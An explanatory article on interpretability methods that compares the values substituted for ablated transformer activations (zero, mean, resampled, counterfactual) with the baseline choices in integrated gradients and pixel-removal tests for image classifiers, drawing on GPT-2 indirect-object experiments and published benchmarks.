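# Choosing what replaces an ablated activation, and the baseline problem in feature attribution

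## Why removing part of a network means writing something in its place

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that examines a neural network's internal computations to explain how it produces its outputs. One of its most common experiments is ablation. A researcher overwrites the output of one part of the network and measures how much worse the network then does at some task. If it does much worse, the researcher takes this as evidence that the part mattered for the task.

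The word "ablation" suggests removal, which is misleading. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, prefer the word "intervention", because activations are "not actually ablated, but rather replaced". Some value always goes in where the old one was, and the researcher has to pick it: zero, an average, or a value from the network's run on another input. Two researchers who pick differently can reach different verdicts on the same part of the same network. (People who explain image classifiers had met a relative of this problem earlier, because they needed a "baseline" image to stand for missing information.)

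### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Ablation papers often use GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by present standards, with 12 layers and 12 attention heads in each, so exhaustive experiments on it take little compute.

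Each token position in the model carries a vector, which is a list of numbers. It starts as an embedding that the model learned for the token and its position, and every layer adds to it. This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and is the only way for layers to exchange information. Researchers say that a component "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it, by which they mean matrix arithmetic.

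Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, forms a weighted sum of what it reads from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, passes each number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the stream's width. The numbers in the longer list are the activations of the layer's neurons.

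Write h for the stream as it enters a layer. The layer then does two additions:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn(h) is the sum of the outputs of the layer's heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) unrolls the recursion to show that, at any depth, the stream equals the original embedding plus the output of every head and every MLP layer so far. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

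Layer normalisation, which rescales the stream according to its own spread before a component reads it, complicates ablation. Barez and colleagues leave it out of their equations, reasoning that for a fixed input it does little more than multiply everything by a constant. That is reasonable for an ordinary run, but an ablation changes the vector whose spread sets the constant. Overwriting one head's output therefore also slightly rescales what later components read from all the other heads.

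### Why there is no "absent" state

A component is any part of the network whose output a researcher can overwrite, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or a single direction in the space of possible outputs. Its activation is the value it outputs on a given input.

Deleting a head's term from the sum is the same as setting that term to zero, so even deletion writes a value in the head's place. Every later component still receives a vector of the same dimension and computes something from it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) write in *Interpretability in the Wild*, about their own first attempt at ablation, that "0 is an arbitrary value" and that later parts of the network may depend on a component's average output as a sort of built-in constant.

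Suppose a head's output along some direction averages 5 and varies between 4 and 6 depending on the input, and a later neuron subtracts 5 from that output. In the full model, the neuron's result lies between −1 and 1. Deleting the head sets its output to 0, so the result becomes −5. Nothing in the neuron's input marks the information as missing, so the 0 acts as an extreme value and affects whatever the neuron feeds into.

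If we trained a new network without the head, its other weights would come out differently, and the experiment would no longer be about the original network. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, therefore require that an ablated model differ from the full one only in the value of the ablated component. They write M_A(x, a) for the output of model M on input x when component A has the value a. In an ordinary run, a is A(x), the activation that the component normally produces on x. An ablation must replace A(x) with another value, because M_A(x, a) is undefined without a value for a.

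### A running example

Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification, a small language task that has since become a standard test case. Each prompt names two people and then repeats one of the names as the giver, and the model should complete the sentence with the other name. In the version that Li and Janson use, the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", and the right continuation is "John". Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in first names, places and objects that are each one token long, so that positions line up from prompt to prompt.

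GPT-2 small is good at this, but its measured accuracy depends on the scoring. Over 100,000 prompts, it gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a more recent audit of the same model, reports an accuracy of about 80%. The gap probably comes from different definitions of success. It is much easier for the right name to be more probable than one other name than to be the most probable token in the vocabulary, and its average probability in the 2022 experiments was only 49%.

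### One patching run, step by step

Activation patching means overwriting an activation with one from another run of the model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) sets out the procedure, which applies directly to the two names. One example is the attention head that Wang and colleagues label 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) at the last position of the prompt.

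1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", and record the logits for "John" and "Mary".
2. Run it on a second prompt with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave the apple to". Store the activation of head 9.9 at the last position.
3. Run the clean prompt again. When the computation reaches head 9.9 at the last position, discard the head's output and write the stored activation in its place. Everything earlier is unchanged, and the model recomputes everything later from the altered stream.
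4. Record the logits for "John" and "Mary" again, and compare them with those from the first step.

The experiment therefore takes two prompts and three forward passes, and *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, describes it the same way. Ablation with zeros is the same except that it skips the second step. Researchers define "ablation" differently. Heimersheim and Nanda mostly use it for zeroing and contrast it with patching, while Li and Janson count patched values as one way to ablate. The broader definition is more convenient. It covers any overwriting meant to show how the model does without the information a component carried, whether or not the new value comes from another run.

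The model recomputes everything after the overwritten point, so the change in step 4 includes whatever later heads do differently. To isolate the direct effect, Wang and colleagues used a variant called path patching, in which the new value reaches the output without passing through any other head. Overwriting head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name. These three heads put most of their attention weight on that name (0.59 on average) and copy whatever name they attend to into the output, which is why they are called "Name Mover Heads". Overwriting head 10.7 or 11.10 raised the preference for the right name.

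### Measuring the change

Step 4 needs a number for how far the output moved. Three measures recur.

Cross-entropy loss, which training minimizes, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. If the correct token is "John" and the model gives it a probability of 0.49, the loss is −ln 0.49, or about 0.71.

The logit difference is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Since softmax divides both by the same total, this equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. GPT-2 small's average on the task is 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one.

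KL divergence compares the whole output, token by token. With p for the full model's probabilities and q for the ablated model's, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) · ln( p(t) / q(t) ),

where the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two outputs agree exactly and positive otherwise.

The logit difference, the loss and the KL divergence can disagree about the same ablation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model gives "John" a probability of 0.49 and "Mary" 0.014, and that overwriting some component halves both and spreads the lost probability proportionally over all other tokens. The logit difference does not change, because the ratio between the two names' probabilities stays the same. But the loss nearly doubles, from 0.71 to 1.41, and the KL divergence is about 0.15. A researcher who used only the logit difference would call the component irrelevant, which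 is true for choosing between the two names, but would miss that it makes the model more likely to continue with a name.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most for exploratory work, partly for this selectivity and partly because components add to logits, so a head's contribution has roughly the same size regardless of the other components. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can mislead in ablation experiments in particular, because damage that flattens the whole output also lowers the wrong name's probability, which looks like an improvement if the wrong name was originally the more probable one. KL divergence penalises any departure from the original output, in either direction, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the task.

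A head's "importance" for the task is then the change in the chosen measure when its activation is overwritten, averaged over many prompts. Li and Janson compare the ablated model's predictions with the full model's instead of with the right answers, and call the resulting rise in loss the ablation loss gap. If the loss is cross-entropy against the full model's probabilities, this gap is the average KL divergence. Both results depend on the prompts, so a head that scores near zero on these prompts may have a large effect on other text.

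### Necessary or sufficient

Overwriting one component and leaving the rest alone tests whether that component is necessary, but the test easily fails when the network has redundant components. Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to collapse when they overwrote all three Name Mover Heads, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now copied the right name to the output and made up for nearly all of the loss. Wang and colleagues guess that this comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network, but they did not test it.

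Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain the difficulty. If a behaviour needs both component A and component B, overwriting either one breaks it, so the test detects both. If either component is enough, the behaviour survives when only one is overwritten, and the test detects neither. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, conclude that importance may not belong to a single head, since the effect of removing one depends on which others are present.

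The converse experiment keeps a few components and overwrites the rest, to see whether those few are sufficient. This is how researchers usually check a circuit, meaning a subset of components and connections that they claim carries out a task. Wang and colleagues kept a circuit of 26 heads, each only at particular token positions. They overwrote the other heads with averages and left the MLP layers untouched. The logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit retains 87% of the performance on that measure.

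A circuit can also pass a sufficiency test while missing part of the mechanism, for example if it contains only one of two redundant routes through the network. A harder check is to overwrite the same heads in the circuit and in the full model and see whether the two still agree. The two agreed for most sets of heads tested, but a search for the worst case found sets where their logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, so the 26 heads are evidently not the whole mechanism.

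The two experiments also differ in how much the researcher writes into the network. Testing head 9.9 at one position means supplying a single vector. The 26-head circuit covers only 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position, so testing it means supplying values for the other 98.9%, and the 87% score was measured with those values in place. Values other than averages would have given the circuit's heads different inputs and might have changed the score.

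## How the choice of baseline changed explanations of image classifiers

An image classifier takes the colour values of a picture's pixels and outputs a score for each label it has learned, such as "goldfinch" or "killer whale". Feature attribution divides one of those scores among the input's features, here the pixels, giving each a number for how much it raised or lowered the score. Researchers usually display the numbers as a heatmap over the picture.

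To measure how much a pixel contributed to a classifier's score, we have to compare that score with the score without the pixel. But a classifier needs a value for every pixel, just as a transformer needs a value for every attention head. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan therefore define attribution relative to a baseline, a second input that stands for missing information, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). They held that "a natural baseline exists" for most networks, and that for object recognition it is a black image.

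### Integrated gradients

The simplest measure of a pixel's influence is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. The gradient fails when the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though raising it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Real classifiers level off in the same way. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, plotted the score for the correct label as a baseline was gradually changed into a photograph, and found that the score rose early and then barely moved.

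Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, adds up the gradients along that whole route. With f for the score, x for the input and x′ for the baseline, the credit for pixel i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, this amounts to a photograph fading in from darkness. In practice a computer averages the gradients at evenly spaced points along the line, and Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 of them. (Researchers have since applied the same formula to internal activations.)

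The attributions always add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. To see why, write g(α) for the score at the point x′ + α(x − x′). By the chain rule,

dg/dα = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). The right side becomes the sum of the attributions, so

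Σ_i IG_i(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

This argument holds for any baseline x′, so completeness doesn't help in choosing one. In the one-input network above, the input x = 2 gets a credit of 1 with a baseline of 0, 0.5 with a baseline of 0.5, and 0 with a baseline of 1, and all three attributions satisfy completeness.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is close to zero. The attributions then add up to roughly f(x), and a reader can interpret them without thinking about the baseline. But this constrains only the total, so two baseline images that both score near zero for "goldfinch" can still produce very different heatmaps for the same input.

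### Blindness to the baseline's own colour

The first factor in the formula, x_i − x′_i, is zero whenever a pixel has the same value as the baseline. If the baseline is black, black pixels get zero credit, however much the classifier depends on them. In one example from Sturmfels and colleagues, the heatmap for a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale. If the baseline is another constant colour, pixels of that colour get zero credit instead.

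They also give the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk from health records and has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a researcher explains its predictions with a baseline of all zeros, a blood sugar of 0 is the same as the baseline value, so it gets no credit for the high predicted risk, although a level of 0 would be fatal.

This behaviour is reasonable if the baseline really means "missing", because a feature at its baseline value is then missing and should get no credit. Sturmfels and colleagues accept this. But the number 0 then means both "no reading" and "a reading of zero", and the formula treats them alike. The ambiguity is often worse outside images. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) points to variables that code four categories as 0, 1, 2 and 3, where 0 is just one of the categories. *Constructing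 sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues, 2024) studies particle collisions, where an angle of 0 is a specific direction and some quantities cannot be 0, so a vector of zeros may describe no possible collision.

### What each baseline assumes

A black baseline assumes that darkness carries no information. This is plausible for a bright object at night and false for a black cat. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, acknowledge that it suppresses dark features that people would consider important. (Sundararajan was also the first author of the 2017 paper.)

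A mean-colour baseline rests on the assumption that the average colour best represents a missing pixel. It is less extreme than black but still constant, so pixels close to the average colour get almost no credit. Xu and colleagues mention another remedy, which is to average the attributions from a black baseline and a white one. However, in a linear model f(x) = Σ w_i x_i + b, this gives mid-grey pixels no credit. The gradient for pixel i is always w_i, so integrated gradients gives it w_i(x_i − x′_i), where x′_i is the baseline value. With black as 0 and white as 1, the average of the two attributions is w_i(x_i − 0.5), which is zero at mid-grey.

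The maximum-distance baseline removes the blind spot by giving each pixel the permitted value farthest from its actual one, so no pixel can match its baseline. Bright pixels become black and dark ones become white, which produces a kind of high-contrast negative in which the object's outline may still be visible. Sturmfels and colleagues object that the attributions then no longer compare the input with an absence of information.

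Using a blurred copy of the input as the baseline is closer to what people usually mean by missing visual information. The assumption is that the information is in the detail and that smooth areas of colour contain none. But pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change when blurred, so they get little credit, and the heatmap favours edges and fine texture over large, even surfaces.

Xu and colleagues' method, Blur Integrated Gradients, follows a path from a heavily blurred picture to the sharp one. They argue that a perturbation should only destroy features, because if it also creates some, the score may change because the classifier has detected something new. Gaussian blur provably creates no new light or dark spots as it gets stronger, whereas fading towards black can deepen existing dark spots, and mixing in noise can create new ones. They present the method as needing no baseline,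 but a researcher still has to decide how much blur leaves no information. The method also still seems to favour edges. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, found that heatmaps from Blur Integrated Gradients mostly traced the object's silhouette.

A uniform noise baseline gives every pixel a random permitted value, while a Gaussian one adds random noise to the actual image. Both treat neighbouring pixels as independent, although in photographs they are not. A single draw also has scattered blind spots where a random value happens to be close to the real one. In a picture of a starfish, Xu and colleagues found that a random baseline produced credit outside the relevant region, and they blamed features introduced by the noise. Averaging over many draws reduces both problems but requires more computation, and they regard it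 as a "heuristic fix".

### Expected gradients: from a baseline to a distribution

If we are going to average over many baselines anyway, they might as well be real images. Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced expected gradients, which takes its baselines from the training data:

EG_i(x) = E[ (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i ]

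Here E is an average over random draws of a training image x′ and a number α between 0 and 1. For each draw, the computer mixes the input with x′ in the proportion set by α, computes the gradient at the mixture, and multiplies it by the difference between the input and x′. The attribution is the average of these products over many draws.

Completeness still holds, but in a different form. The attributions now add up to f(x) minus the average score over the baselines, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) explains for random baselines in general. They therefore explain why the picture's score differs from the classifier's typical score, rather than from its score for a black square. Sturmfels and colleagues note that the sum takes more samples to converge than with a single baseline.

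Erion and colleagues write that their method "eliminates a hyperparameter choice required by integrated gradients". Sturmfels and colleagues object that someone still has to choose the distribution the baselines come from, and they ask whether this only postpones the problem. In a linear model, it does. Averaging the attribution w_i(x_i − x′_i) over training images x′ gives w_i times the difference between x_i and that pixel's average value. Integrated gradients gives the same result with the mean image as the baseline, so a pixel at its average value gets zero attribution. In a deep network the gradients vary from path to path, so the terms need not cancel exactly, but sampling real images does not guarantee that such a pixel gets a nonzero attribution.

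In the particle-physics study, the ranking of features depended on the distribution used for the baseline. Bardhan and colleagues trained a classifier to separate simulated collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy quark from ten kinds of ordinary background collision. They averaged over background collisions only, because physicists want to know what sets the new particle apart from them. They weighted the ten kinds either equally or by how often each occurs at the Large Hadron Collider. With equal weights, the masses of certain particle jets ranked among the top five features, as they did with a baseline of zeros. With realistic weights they ranked much lower, which is more believable because those masses do little to separate the two classes. The researchers also retrained classifiers on only the top-ranked features. With up to about 15 features, those chosen using either averaged baseline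 worked better than those chosen using the zero baseline, and the two weightings differed only slightly.

Sampling from training data also leaves open how a missing feature should relate to the features that remain. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish marginal definitions of absence, which draw the missing values from the reference data regardless of the rest of the input, from conditional ones, which draw only values that fit the rest. If one pixel is missing from a blue sky, the marginal definition may fill it with green from a photograph of a forest, while the conditional one will almost always fill it with blue. The definitions agree only when the features are independent. Conditional filling keeps the input realistic, but it requires estimating how thousands of pixels depend on one another. The survey concludes that "there is no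 assumption-free feature-attribution method", which seems right to me for the options above.

### Testing baselines by removing pixels

Looking at heatmaps is a poor way to choose between baselines, because it favours those that match what a person expects. To show this, Sturmfels and colleagues altered the top left corner of images of handwritten digits so that its brightness indicated the correct digit. A network trained on these images was over 99% accurate and relied heavily on the corner. Expected gradients correctly highlighted the corner, but a simple edge detector, which does not use the network, produced a more convincing picture of a digit.

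A removal test evaluates pixel attributions by measurement instead of human judgement. Researchers rank the pixels by attribution, overwrite the top-ranked ones, and record how far the classifier's score falls. A faster fall counts as a better ranking. But the test, like the attribution method, needs a replacement value for the pixels. I will call this value the fill, to distinguish it from the attribution method's baseline.

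Sturmfels and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, using either the mean or a blurred copy of the picture as the fill. Baselines from the training data and from uniform noise beat most of the others. The blurred baseline also did well, and it matched the best baselines when the fill was blurred too. This match looks circular, because a method that defines missing information as blur will tend to pick out the pixels that change most under blurring, and a test that blurs pixels will then confirm the choice. Sturmfels and colleagues wondered whether uniform noise would likewise do better with a noise fill, but did not test this. Their evidence is only suggestive, since they tried one strength of blur and called their settings "somewhat arbitrary".

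Results from tabular data suggest that a baseline's performance depends on more than whether it matches the fill. Haug and colleagues ran removal tests on five datasets with four attribution methods, filling the removed features with random noise. The uniform and maximum-distance baselines often did little or no better than a random one, although the uniform baseline had done well on photographs. Haug and colleagues suggest that this is because both produce values far from anything in the data. Constant, blurred, Gaussian and training-average baselines generally did better, but no baseline was best throughout.

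### Retraining after removal

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues warned that the score in a removal test might fall "simply because the network has never seen anything like it in training". Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured the size of this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). When they overwrote a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the mean colour, a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained from scratch on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%.

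So most of the information needed for the task was still there, and the original network's collapse is weak evidence of which pixels carried it. But the two figures do not isolate the effect of unfamiliar inputs, because the new classifier could also learn to use the remaining tenth of the pixels in ways the original never needed.

Hooker and colleagues turned this into a test, remove and retrain, usually shortened to ROAR:

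1. Compute attributions for every picture in the training and test sets.
2. Overwrite the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each picture with the mean colour.
3. Train new classifiers from scratch on the altered pictures, five for each setting.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of classifiers trained after random removal.

The first check of the procedure used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and a deliberately wrong ranking that put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the uninformative features were removed, so the wrong ranking looked good. When the model was retrained, accuracy held until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative ones were left to remove.

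On three large image datasets, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than removing pixels at random. Two methods that combine attributions from many noisy copies of a picture did far better. Hooker and colleagues computed integrated gradients only with a black baseline, and then filled the removed pixels with the mean colour, so we cannot tell from their result how the other baselines would have done.

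Retraining also has a weakness, which Sturmfels and colleagues illustrate with two strongly correlated features. Suppose a model uses only the first feature, and an attribution method correctly gives that feature all the credit. If we remove it and retrain, the new model learns to use the second feature and is about as accurate as before, so the attribution scores poorly even though it was correct. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of some information is removed, and they remove pixels in several stages partly for this reason. But each stage still measures the accuracy of a retrained network rather than the original. The same objection applies to retraining a language model without one of its heads, and it is part of a wider dispute over whether attributions should be true to the model or true to the data.

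In photographs, the correlated features are mostly neighbouring pixels. A scattered heatmap removes isolated pixels, whose values a new network can infer from those around them, while a smooth heatmap removes whole patches. One would therefore expect the test to favour smooth heatmaps, and there is some evidence that it does. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, removing pixels in the order given by integrated gradients had no effect on accuracy until 70% were gone. Smoothing the heatmaps of the paper's own method raised their score to match that of the competing methods with the smoothest heatmaps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also describes a persistent bias towards blurriness in the test.

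### How the fill and the baseline reorder the methods

Removal without retraining remains common because it takes much less compute. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the results of such removal depend on the fill. It scored over 15 attribution methods on more than 2,000 ImageNet images with the deletion metric, which overwrites pixels from the highest-ranked down and adds up the classifier's score along the way. A lower total is better. The fills included black, the mean, noise, blur-like local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed so much between fills that a researcher could favour a particular method by choosing the fill.

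They show that this happens even in a linear model. Overwriting pixel i with zero lowers the output by w_i x_i, so the best ranking orders pixels by that product, as integrated gradients with a zero baseline does. Adding random noise to pixel i changes the output by an amount that depends on w_i and not on x_i, so the best ranking depends on the weights alone. Take two pixels, one with weight 1 and value 0.9, the other with weight 2 and value 0.1. The first matters more if the fill is zero (0.9 against 0.2), and the second matters more if the fill adds noise. (Picard and colleagues conclude that plain gradients are optimal in the noise case. Since their noise is always positive, it raises the output wherever the weight is positive, and the order should strictly be reversed. The dependence on the fill is unaffected.)

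The insertion metric instead starts from a picture made entirely of fill and restores the top-ranked pixels first. Its rankings were much more stable on the same classifier. Worryingly, this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from pictures far outside the training distribution, judged by the distance between the network's internal response to them and its response to the nearest training image. Picard and colleagues argue that the metric mostly measures how quickly a method makes the picture resemble the training data.

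Ideally, a fill would remove information and still leave a fairly natural input, but among existing fills, those that removed information more effectively also produced stranger inputs. The classifier even assigned most pictures made only of fill to some class with confidence. Fills from a generative model have a different problem. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a generative model will probably replace the snow with more snow, which leaves the classifier's evidence in the picture.

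They propose searching for an image that sets the activations just before the classifier's output layer to zero. This gave a better trade-off than the existing fills on their measures. Part of the improvement follows from how they measure the removal of information, however, because they use how small the output scores become, and zero activations reduce those scores to the output layer's constant terms.

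The attribution method's baseline can change the order as well. Kim and colleagues compared integrated gradients with two variants that take a different route from the baseline to the input. Guided integrated gradients first changes the pixels with the smallest gradients, and their own spectral version brings in large-scale structure before detail. They used 500 ImageNet pictures and scored each method by its insertion score minus its deletion score, with higher being better:

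| Baseline | Integrated gradients | Guided version | Spectral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.156 | 0.254 | 0.345 |
| Mean colour | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.325 |
| Blurred input | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.314 |

Integrated gradients scores almost twice as high with a blurred baseline as with a black one, and the three methods rank differently under each baseline. The absolute numbers should be read with some caution, because Picard and colleagues found that rankings based on the same difference between insertion and deletion still changed with the fill. Kim and colleagues use the table to argue that their method is robust to the baseline, and its scores do vary least. But their main comparison gives all three methods a black baseline, where the spectral version leads ordinary integrated gradients by 0.19, compared with 0.01 under a blurred baseline.

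## What zero, mean, resampled and counterfactual replacements do

Researchers who ablate part of a language model must choose what replaces its output, much as they must choose a baseline image in feature attribution. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) lists three replacements in common use: zero, the component's average output, and its output on a different input. Some researchers instead take the value from a specially matched input, or add random noise to the original value.

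As before, M_A(x, a) is the model's output on input x when component A has the value a, and A(x) is the value that A normally produces. Write D for the collection of inputs under study, such as the prompts with two names, and X′ for an input drawn at random from D without regard to x. With this notation, the replacements that Li and Janson define are:

| Replacement | Output of the ablated model | Does the new value depend on x? |
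|---|---|---|
| Zero | M_A(x, 0) | No |
| Mean | M_A(x, E[A(X′)]) | No |
| Resample | M_A(x, A(X′)) | No |
| Counterfactual | M_A(x, A(π(x))) | Yes |
| Counterfactual mean | M_A(x, E[A(π(X′))]) | No |
| Added Gaussian noise | M_A(x, A(x) + ε) | Yes |

E is the average over random draws, π(x) is a version of x that differs only in the information under study, and ε is normally distributed noise.

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the new value is statistically independent of the input, and partial if it can depend on the input. A total ablation removes all the information the component's output carried about the input, while a partial one may leave some. A small effect from a partial ablation could therefore mean either that the component is unimportant or that enough of its information survived.

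### Zero

Kadem and Zheng trace zero ablation of attention heads to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 tested the 144 heads of BERT, a language model from Google, and found that most contributed little. The method needs no data beyond the test inputs, and replacing a component's output with zeros amounts to deleting the component. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) uses this to make models smaller. Deleting a head removes 4 × d × d_head weights, where d is the width of the residual stream and d_head is the head's internal width. In GPT-2 small these are 768 and 64, so each deleted head removes almost 197,000 weights.

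*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) zero-ablates attention heads in two ways. Full ablation replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros and recomputes everything after it. Pattern-preserving ablation first runs the model normally and stores every head's attention weights, then zeroes the head in a second run while forcing all the other heads to use their stored weights. Later heads therefore attend to the same positions as before, and the ablation changes only what they copy from those positions.

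The usual complaint about zero ablation is that it removes too much. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies attention heads that emerge when a model gets further training for reasoning, writes a head's output as a fixed average plus a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both. The paper still uses it, to measure how benchmark scores change when a group of heads is completely off, and treats a large drop only as evidence of necessity under complete removal. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also uses zero in its main experiments, but acknowledges that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral and repeats the experiments with averages.

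Zero ablation can also make a circuit look good for a reason unrelated to the circuit. Suppose we keep only the circuit and zero everything else. Some of the zeroed components normally lower the right answer's logit, so without them that logit can end up higher than in the intact model, as *Through the Looking Glass* points out.

### Mean, and the choices inside it

Mean ablation keeps a component's average activation and removes only each input's deviation from it. García-Carrasco and colleagues describe this as replacing the component with a bias term, a constant vector that the model adds to the residual stream on every input.

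Mean replacement avoids the mistake of calling a head important only because later layers rely on the constant part of its output, as with the neuron that subtracts 5 in the earlier example. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) attributes this argument to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and applies it to a transformer trained to predict number sequences. Replacing the outputs of the first-layer heads with their means over 1,000 samples raised the mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and the paper concludes that these heads' outputs hardly depend on the input.

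Mean ablation and resampling preserve whatever is the same for every input in D. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, demonstrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its workings are known exactly. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection matters only because it carries token positions to an attention head. These positions are the same for every input, so resampling preserves them and the connection looks unnecessary, whereas zeroing removes them and makes the connection look essential.

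The mean depends on which inputs a researcher averages over. Li and Janson's formula uses the task's own prompts. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, used the training set because they wanted to remove toxic text from GPT-2's output without harming anything else. Wang and colleagues, who studied the two-name prompts, averaged over prompts with three unrelated names. An average over general text would also remove information that all the two-name prompts share, such as that a name should come next, whereas an average over the task's own prompts would keep it.

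The researcher must also decide whether to average separately at each token position. Wang and colleagues did, but *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a paper on backup heads that take over when others fail, pools all positions of 96 prompts into one average. Suppose a head outputs 10 at the last position of every 15-token prompt and 0 at the other positions. Replacing each output with the average for its position changes nothing. The pooled average is about 0.67, so using it at the last position removes nearly all of the head's output, almost as zero ablation would. Averaging by position only makes sense if each position plays the same role in every prompt, so it suits templates better than ordinary text.

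The number of inputs averaged also matters. Miller and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues used only about seven prompts per template, and that the circuit's score rises steadily as this number grows. A simple calculation suggests why. If A has variance σ² and later layers only add its output to a total, replacing A with an average of n random values causes a mean squared error of σ² + σ²/n. The second term comes from error in the average. Resampling is the case n = 1, where the mean squared error is 2σ². With n = 7 it is about 1.14σ², and with large n it approaches σ².

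### Resampling

Resample ablation replaces the component's activation on x with its activation on another input drawn at random from D. The replacement values are ones the component produces, and they keep the variation that mean ablation removes, but they are independent of x.

The result of resampling depends on the draw, so researchers usually average over many draws. *Conditional Co-Ablation* instead draws one vector per head and holds it fixed, because it compares each head's effect in the intact model with its effect after other heads have been removed, and a fresh draw would add noise. Within that experiment, the replacement is constant, as the mean would be, but it comes from a real prompt. The head's score therefore depends partly on whether the draw was typical.

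Resampling also inserts information about the other input. Suppose the original prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and the random draw is "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave the apple to". On the drawn prompt, head 9.9, the name-copying head from the patching example, attends mostly to "Bob" and raises the logit for "Bob". Inserting that activation into the original run raises the logit for a name that appears nowhere in the original prompt. The mean activation over many prompts would instead raise the logits for many names slightly. The boost to "Bob" would barely change the logit difference between "John" and "Mary", but it would show up in the KL divergence.

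### Counterfactual replacement

In counterfactual ablation, the researcher designs the input that supplies the replacement activation. For the two-name task, π(x) is the prompt from the patching example with three unrelated names, which has no right answer. The replacement activation still reflects the template, the place and the object, but not which of the original names is correct.

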